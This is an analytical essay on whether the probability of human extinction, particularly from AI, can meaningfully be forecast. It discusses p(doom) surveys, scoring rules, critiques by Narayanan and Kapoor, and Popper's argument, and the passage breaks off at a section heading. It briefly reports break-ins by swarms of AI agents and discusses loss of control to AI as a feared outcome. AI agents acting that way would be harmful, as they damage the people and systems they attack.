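# Can the probability of human extinction be forecast?

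## What is being forecast and what a probability of extinction means

A forecast of human extinction gives the probability that every human being will die, usually by some date. Philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters have published probabilities of extinction from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. People normally judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened, but nobody can do that here because an extinction would leave no one to make the comparison. The disagreement over extinction forecasts is mostly about whether this makes them a different kind of thing from weather forecasts or only much harder to get right.

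The disagreement reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI company, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He was speaking for himself and not for the company, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out, and he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about much more capable future systems. In the same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading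 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people now learned that AI researchers routinely exchange such estimates. Researchers informally call them p(doom), the probability that AI causes extinction or some comparable disaster.

Hinton's two remarks need not conflict. Calling 10% "not unreasonable" means only that nothing he knows of rules it out, and the same may be true of 3% or 30%.

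### How far apart the numbers are

One of the largest collections of such figures comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

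The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so the middle half of respondents differ by a factor of up to 25, and a further quarter gave higher answers, some of them 100%. His conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything is a little strong, since three quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, which would be an unacceptable risk of collapse for a bridge. But there are reasons not to rely on the survey. Nine in ten of those invited did not answer. The researchers who ran it think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, and they warn, as Portfolio reports, that even expert opinion may be inaccurate on a question like this. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faulted the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round.

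Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question from the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the paper's main explanation is that people worried about AI chose to come. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the same question from 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This close agreement is weak evidence, because the models very likely learned the number from published polls of experts.

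In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a wider term than extinction, in the next hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He asked readers to take these figures as orders of magnitude, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

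### Different outcomes, deadlines and conditions

Extinction means the death of every human being. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the word literally: "like the last human drawing the last breath", he told CNN (report carried by Scripps News). An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to AI that leaves most people alive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes it as something from which humanity could never recover its full potential. In forecasting studies that use the term, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths.

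Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster cannot consistently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. Existential and global catastrophes overlap, but either can happen without the other. If a plague killed 15% of humanity and the rest recovered, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent takeover that killed nobody would be only an existential catastrophe. Extinction counts as both, however slowly it comes. Even if births dwindled to nothing over two centuries, everyone alive five years before the end would be dead by the end.

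Press reports mix these outcomes. International Business Times described Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a 10–25% range for "civilizational catastrophe" from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the near-certainty of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as different numbers on the same claim, although they refer to different outcomes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on OpenAI's board, spoke in September of "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". By November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) was quoting him on a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Neither statement is a forecast of extinction. Other forecasts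 use a much lower threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

Forecasts of different outcomes can still conflict if a lesser catastrophe is given a lower probability than extinction, which would include it. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, reports that a project in which AI systems make the forecasts puts the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, and if the deaths would come quickly, then the chance of AI killing a billion people by 2050 must also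 exceed 10%. The two forecasts therefore disagree. If the project's figure had been 15%, we couldn't tell from the numbers whether they disagreed.

Differences in deadline cause as much trouble. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gave Hubinger's deadline as "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text. This decade ends with 2030 at the latest, while the next ten years run to 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would require a yearly risk *r* with (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, or about 1.05%. The same 10% by the end of 2030 would require about 2.4% a year. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, which covers more outcomes than extinction, is spread over a century and would require only about 0.1% a year. Few people in this debate believe the yearly risk is constant, but the calculation shows that two people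 who both say "10%" may mean yearly risks that differ by a factor of ten.

Some estimates also carry conditions, and some have no deadline. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If that condition has a 40% chance of holding, this scenario contributes 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, to the overall probability, and any risk that remains if governments or companies do act must be added. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He had given the same figure in an interview without a time horizon. The main AI Impacts question has no time horizon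 either. Human survival to any particular date cannot show that such a forecast was wrong, because extinction could still happen later.

### How forecasters score an ordinary forecast

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, noticed that many experts speak too vaguely to be proved wrong. According to Harford, he responded by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting to see whether it came true.

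Suppose somebody asks whether an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more will strike Japan before the end of 2027, and names the official earthquake catalogue that will settle it. A forecaster answers 80%. When the earthquake comes, or the deadline passes without one, the question resolves, meaning that its outcome is known and anyone can score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. This forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if there is an earthquake and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if there isn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 with an earthquake and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 without one. Closer to zero is better. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong.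 Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and announces *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. If the forecaster believes the chance is 80%, announcing 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while announcing 100% gives 0.20.

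A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, since two years without such an earthquake in Japan would not refute a forecast of 80%. Forecasters earn trust by being calibrated, which means that about 80% of the events to which they gave 80% should happen. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained to CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that "you need to be able to prove or disprove them". Taken strictly, her demand would rule out the earthquake forecast too. But earthquake forecasters can be checked against a long record of resolved questions. Her complaint has force against extinction forecasts because no such record can exist for them.

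Scoring rules break down for extinction forecasts because scores can be recorded only if people survive. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000001, and the second forecaster wins because lower scores are better. If humanity does not survive, the first would have won, by 0.81 to 0.998, but nobody would be left to record it. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* can therefore expect to see a score of (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0 whatever *q* is. The rule that rewarded honesty in the earthquake case now rewards a forecast of zero. Survival to 2036 would also be very weak evidence about who had been right, since the second forecaster gave it a probability of 0.999 and the first 0.9, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

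### Where a probability comes from

Some probabilities come from counting. An insurer finds what share of drivers of a certain age had accidents in past years and uses it as the probability for the next driver of that age. The past drivers are the reference class. Other probabilities come from a model that people have reason to trust. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth in a given year, even though it has never hit anything before. They simulate its orbit many times from slightly different starting values and see what share of the runs end in a collision. Still other probabilities are credences, the degrees of belief a person reports after weighing the available evidence and arguments.

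Hubinger's 10% and the answers to the AI Impacts survey are credences. Ord's list is more mixed, because the asteroid figure can draw on orbits and a record of past impacts, while the AI figure rests largely on judgement. The two figures look equally solid when both are printed as fractions in the same list. Some philosophers hold that a person can always state a credence, however thin the evidence, while others think that with too little evidence there is no credence to state.

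People want a probability of extinction so that they can calculate expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 8.3 billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance that they all die by one in ten thousand saves 830,000 lives in expectation. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do now. A longtermist therefore also counts the future people who would never live if humanity went extinct. If there would be a trillion of them, the same reduction in risk adds another 100 million lives in expectation. These results depend on how accurate the inputs are. If the act really lowers the risk by one in a million, both figures should be a hundred times smaller.

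### What is supposed to set extinction apart

Sceptics and defenders of extinction forecasts tend to mention the same few problems. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to count, and forecasters have to use another reference class, such as the extinction of other species. They also get no feedback; Grey and Segerie note that learning from failure becomes impossible by definition. The forecasting project that Harford describes, in which Tetlock takes part, tries to get round the lack of feedback by also asking about smaller AI disasters, those that kill at least a thousand people or cost at least a billion pounds. People can observe these, and they might learn something from them about larger disasters.

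Extinction forecasts often have long horizons and small probabilities. Small probabilities are hard to check even when questions do resolve. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each were 0.1%, the chance of none would be 90%. So if none of the hundred events happened, we could hardly tell whether the true chance of each was 1% or 0.1%. The long horizon and small probability apply to Ord's asteroid estimate but not to Hubinger's claim, which has a ten-year deadline and a probability as large as that of many everyday risks.

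A forecast of extinction can also change the probability of extinction. If a warning of 10% moves governments to act, the danger may fall and the warning may later look foolish. Forecasters may also count the expected response in advance. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters have presumably already allowed for regulation, so one cannot use their low numbers to argue that regulation is unnecessary. Economists and epidemiologists know this problem well, and engineers give probabilities for first-time events, so of these features only the complete lack of feedback seems peculiar to extinction.

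### Separate questions under one number

Much of the dispute in September 2026 conflated four questions that can have different answers. The first is whether anyone can give a number, and Hubinger gave one. The second is whether there is reason to trust it. Hinton found 10% not unreasonable, but he has also said on CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The third is whether the number is large enough to act on. In another comment under Hanania's article, a reader argues that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy. If that is right, the spread in the survey matters less than it seems. The fourth is whether action would change the probability. Someone might accept the 10% and still think that no law or research programme would change it, in which case the expected value of trying is nil, however great the danger.

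Sceptics can also confuse three different claims: that the probability of extinction is zero, that extinction has no probability, and that the probability is unreliable. Giving extinction a probability of zero is a forecast, and a bolder one than Hubinger's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Zero times anything is zero, so no discovery could ever raise it. Saying that extinction has no probability is declining to forecast. In that case 0% is as baseless as 10%, and the expected value of preventing extinction is undefined rather than zero. Calling the probability unreliable means accepting some number, say 5%, and expecting that the next good argument could move it to 1% or 20%. Someone who says that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, but then plans as if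 it were zero, has made an estimate without giving an argument for it.

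## The view that AI extinction estimates are too unreliable for policy

Hinton called these estimates wild guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that nobody has justified any particular probability well enough for a government to act on it. They republished the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was in the news, and added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

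Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. They think anyone who gives a 10% chance of human extinction from AI should be asked for evidence too.

### What could support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is induction, which estimates a probability from how often something happened in a reference class of similar cases. If a car insurer chose a different set of past drivers, its estimate might change by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. A reference class is harder to choose for more unusual events. No country had left the euro when people began to forecast a Greek exit, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction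 caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

A deductive estimate comes from a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this approach works for asteroids, because asteroids are a purely physical system. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing a human brain does and assumed that a machine would need about as much to match it. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions tenuous. Even a correct estimate of the computing needed would only help predict when such a machine would arrive, not whether it would kill anyone.

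That leaves subjective estimates, or credences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement is not a separate source of support, because it must also draw on past cases or a model, even if the forecaster doesn't have to show which. They examined the reasons people gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction, where some estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and found the kind of speculation that anyone might produce. One reason was that AI might accidentally kill us by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

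Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's extinction estimate, just as a good record on elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about aliens. They calculate that scores on ordinary questions cannot show whether a forecaster habitually overstates tiny probabilities. Averaging many forecasts does not help either if all the forecasters lack evidence and share the same biases.

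One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments would also count against an astronomer's forecast, which the two do not treat as a guess. Careful forecasters add an allowance for the chance that their model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the final figure must be a guess, because no model can supply that allowance. But an astronomer's model could be wrong too. A forecast's reliability depends on how large the allowance has to be, and for AI it may well outweigh everything else in the estimate.

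Narayanan and Kapoor concede more than their essay's title suggests. They largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", and they accept that better evidence could one day make extinction forecasts usable, though they don't expect it. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private companies. They want more forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of ability or effects on jobs, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. But they think even a milestone forecast can mean little. They agreed with forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought the forecast meant little because the question defined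 parity by performance in exams.

If the missing reference class is a matter of degree, a government needs a standard for how much support an estimate must have before it considers it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this standard should depend on what the government wants to do.

### Restricting people on the strength of a guess

Proponents of this view argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts them, whereas someone offering odds on the Kentucky Derby does not. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. Such a restriction would cost some companies a great deal and others nothing. If the companies that lost money asked why, officials could only pass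 on the forecaster's reasons, and the companies would not have to accept a forecaster's hunch.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this question in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Requiring a licence to develop certain models restricts people in a way that funding research on defences does not, and they see no clear way to quantify that difference in a cost-benefit analysis. They also report that many scholars opposed a California AI safety bill because they thought the state was exceeding its authority, based on premises they did not share.

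According to this argument, a state cannot justify restrictions by citing a 10% chance of extinction that nobody can demonstrate, even if the figure is correct. The argument is narrower than the essay's title because it applies only to restrictions. A government could still use the same unreliable 10% to decide how much to spend on safety research, which would restrict people only through the taxes that pay for it.

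Leaving AI companies unregulated also imposes risks on people. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared the situation to that of the bankers in 2008. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe, and nobody has justified that belief to them either. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle limits what the state may do to its citizens, so someone who thinks the state must also protect citizens from one another will not find it decisive.

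In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), however, the two say there is nothing wrong with applying expected-value reasoning to biological risks. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. The 1918 influenza is a precedent for such a pandemic, and most preparations are cheap and restrict hardly anyone. Extinction from AI has no precedent, and some proposed remedies are expensive and coercive. Because the cases differ in both respects, the comparison cannot show whether the lack of a precedent alone would be enough to rule out using an estimate in policy.

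### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are inflated, partly because of who makes them. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Anyone who expects AI to be that powerful can reasonably expect it to be dangerous. Many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good and in which worry about AI is common. A high p(doom) may also draw people to forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, the essay claims, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show identity and commitment.

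Selection can move a median, as the answers from the Harvard audience showed, and it can move it down as well as up. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it, and companies pay high salaries to people who do build it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons for underestimation but find them less persuasive than the reasons for overestimation.

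Narayanan and Kapoor's other two reasons concern how forecasts are scored. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, and they infer that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report a number near the top of it. They add in a footnote that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, although the median might be closer to what the forecasters believe.

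A forecaster might think the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.2%, more than twenty times higher. If the five possibilities really are equally likely, the overall chance of extinction is 2.2%, and an expected-value calculation needs that figure, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. The logarithmic rule doesn't favour the top of the range. Announcing 10% would lower this forecaster's expected score by about 0.048 compared with announcing 2.2%, and announcing 0.1% would lower it by the same amount. The infinite penalty is a reason to avoid announcing zero, but not to announce more than 2.2%, except for forecasters who care more about avoiding a ruinous score than about getting a good average. The suspicion that estimates are inflated therefore has to rest on selection and identity.

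In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Out of modesty, he rejects 1% as overconfident and says 5%, about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000. People can also lower their estimates because they expect the future to resemble the present.

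The same article reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million. Changing how the question was asked lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, so it is hard to treat either figure as a settled belief about AI. AI researchers and trained forecasters might give more consistent answers. But this result is better evidence of unreliability than any argument about scoring rules, though it doesn't show whether the estimates given as percentages are too high or those given as odds are too low.

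### Scattered answers and missing conversations

Véliz puts more weight on the disagreement among forecasters. In 2023, nine expert forecasters as a group gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with top records on short-range questions) and other experts produced estimates of 2.1% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.38% for extinction. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), quoted in The Irish Times, Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and that we therefore probably can't learn much about the world from them.

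Some of that gap comes from the different deadlines. If the yearly risk were constant, 30.5% by 2200 would mean about 15% by 2100. That is still seven times the other study's figure for a smaller disaster, so at least one of the two groups is badly wrong, though not necessarily both. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and she could not think so if she were entirely clueless.

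She also believes that publishing such forecasts does harm, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. Harford has a different worry, which would remain even if the numbers were accurate. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would therefore not have saved them from a bad strategy. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a way to avoid discussing how to regulate AI and stop it from killing everyone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise calls for examining how a catastrophe could actually happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking figures.

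Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's 10% estimate started a public conversation. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that real break-ins by swarms of AI agents the summer before had received only a small fraction of that coverage. They also note that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, whereas they would call someone an optimist only if the number were about a thousand times smaller. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

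### In defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied a few weeks after the essay first appeared. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", a reader cannot tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. She points to an old survey in which 23 NATO officers assigned very different probabilities to such phrases.

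One of her examples shows that numbers can expose inconsistent beliefs, though she intended it to make a different point. She imagines somebody who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But anyone who accepts the last two figures must already believe that the attack followed by extinction has a chance of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the starting figure for extinction by any route. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the person had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would be worrying.

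Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, however, is about accuracy, which consistency does not establish. As evidence of accuracy, Hickman cites the Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but they had troop movements to watch and got their answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for events like this. Hickman is more persuasive when she says that it is less important for policymakers to know the exact p(doom) than to know which events should alarm them. Identifying those events would also partly answer Harford, since forecasters would have to discuss how a catastrophe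 might happen.

Readers of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first carried the essay, objected that nobody can support an estimate of 0.01% any better than one of 10%. One reader imagined reliable news that aliens would arrive in 20 years. We would have no useful reference class and very little theory, but it would still be foolish not to prepare. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. This argument doesn't need an exact estimate, but someone still has to show that the risk is above some threshold.

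Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on advocates of restrictions, who cite high estimates and so must justify them and address any suspicion of upward bias. If people ever use low estimates to argue for restrictions, the two say, those estimates will deserve the same scrutiny. This is a sensible rule for deciding who must make the case for a licence or a ban. But it doesn't make low estimates any better supported than high ones, and it doesn't help an official decide how much to spend on safety research.

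### Would restrictions raise the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. This is a positive claim about how a policy changes a probability, so they cannot defend it by appealing to the burden of proof.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could argue that restricting AI increases the risk without knowing how large the risk is, much as a driver can know that a seat belt helps without knowing the chance of a crash. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how restrictions might do this. If only a few companies may hold powerful AI, many products depend on the same few models, and a single flaw exposes them all. Only those companies' own researchers can study the models closely enough to make them safer. Governments that rely on keeping AI scarce may neglect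 the defences they would need if a model leaked. If restrictions had only effects like these, one could conclude that they increase the risk without estimating any probabilities.

But Narayanan and Kapoor grant in the same essay that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, and they call the consequences of policy choices uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". Let *s* be the probability that a superintelligence of the feared kind is coming. Suppose that restrictions lower the chance of extinction by *a* if it is coming and raise it by *b* if it isn't. Restrictions then raise the overall risk only if (1 − *s*)*b* is greater than *sa*, that is, if *s* is less than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 5 percentage points and *b* is 0.1 percentage points, *s* would have to be below about 2%. So Narayanan and Kapoor need a view about *s*, even though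 there is no reference class or settled theory to base it on. They wouldn't need one if they could show that restrictions raise the risk even when a superintelligence is coming. In one passage they do say that such measures increase the risks they are supposed to prevent, but this is hard to reconcile with their admission that the measures might help.

A more modest claim is still defensible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls such restrictions "more onerous and less effective" than resilience, which means spreading defences across society. People can test part of that claim on ordinary cyberattacks, without estimating the probability of extinction.

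### The difference a policy makes

An official who had a perfectly reliable p(doom) still wouldn't know what a law would achieve. Another reader of AI Snake Oil explained why this is harder to find out for AI than for other dangers. With asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With climate change, one can project emissions without any climate policy. With AI, if people do nothing, there is no AI and no risk. A baseline in which companies make AI more capable but no safer is unrealistic, because customers want systems that do what they ask, so companies work on control as part of making a product. The reader saw no way to define a "no mitigation" baseline and concluded that probabilities of extinction from AI are useless. Somebody replied that a factory farmer also has a commercial reason to keep cows alive, and we don't expect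 the farmer to treat them well. This is a fair reason to think that companies will do too little, but it doesn't show how to define the baseline.

An official can choose between two policies, such as a licensing law and the law as it stands, by comparing the probability of extinction under each, without a single overall estimate, p(doom). The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses such a difference to defend a new institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth would save only 830,000. His calculation does not include p(doom), but the reduction cannot be larger than p(doom).

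Gowers does not claim to know that mathematicians can achieve the 0.1 percentage points, and such a figure is no easier to support than p(doom). Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10% under present law and 9% with licensing. If both figures are three times too high, licensing still lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. But if only the 9% is wrong, and the true figure is 11%, licensing makes extinction more likely.

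## The view that the future of knowledge cannot be given probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor treat extinction from AI as a very hard forecasting problem, but other sceptics deny that it can be forecast at all. Whether AI kills everyone will depend on what people, and perhaps machines, discover in the coming years. These sceptics argue that nobody can know a discovery before somebody makes it, so nobody can work out a probability for anything that depends on it, and an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction is meaningless.

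### Popper's argument

The main argument for this view comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws by which history moves from one stage to the next. His argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
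3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails, because it needs such a science.

Popper thought the second step almost obvious. If knowledge grows, he wrote, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future invention and explain how it works would already have invented it. He also claimed to have a formal proof, which came out only in 1982. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

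*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not know how much more food later farmers would learn to grow. Marx went wrong partly because his own work added to what people knew. Capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them.

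Popper's followers sometimes leave out a limit he put on his conclusion. He said that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions, and that his argument applied to history only so far as new knowledge influences it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought unconditional prediction was impossible in the social sciences. Some warnings about AI are conditional, such as the title of a book Soares co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Popper allowed claims of this form, but they would still need a well-tested theory behind them, as an economist's prediction does.

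### From prediction to probability

Popper does not mention probabilities in his five steps. Marx said that capitalism must collapse, whereas Hubinger says only that there is more than a 10% chance of extinction. To rule out Hubinger's claim, a sceptic must also assume that nobody can give a probability to something that nobody can predict.

The physicist David Deutsch supplied this premise in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Zender's *The Unknowable Future* summarises his distinction between prediction, which follows from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Deutsch holds that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. In Russian roulette, anyone who understands how a revolver works can calculate the player's odds of dying. Nobody can calculate such odds for civilisation, he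 argues, because people will have new ideas and we cannot yet list the possible outcomes.

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes had earlier made a similar distinction for a different reason. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, such as many business decisions. Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a given copper price twenty years ahead.

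Neither Knight nor Keynes thought that people could do without estimates. Knight observed that business people make them and even judge how good they are. Keynes said that the need to act makes us behave as if we had calculated the probabilities. Some of the cases they called uncertain have turned out to be partly forecastable. One of Keynes's examples was a European war, yet forecasters on Metaculus did well on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Knight and Keynes therefore give good reasons to think that estimates of extinction currently lack a basis, but they don't support Deutsch's stronger claim that such estimates could never have one.

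### Unknown discoveries with foreseeable effects

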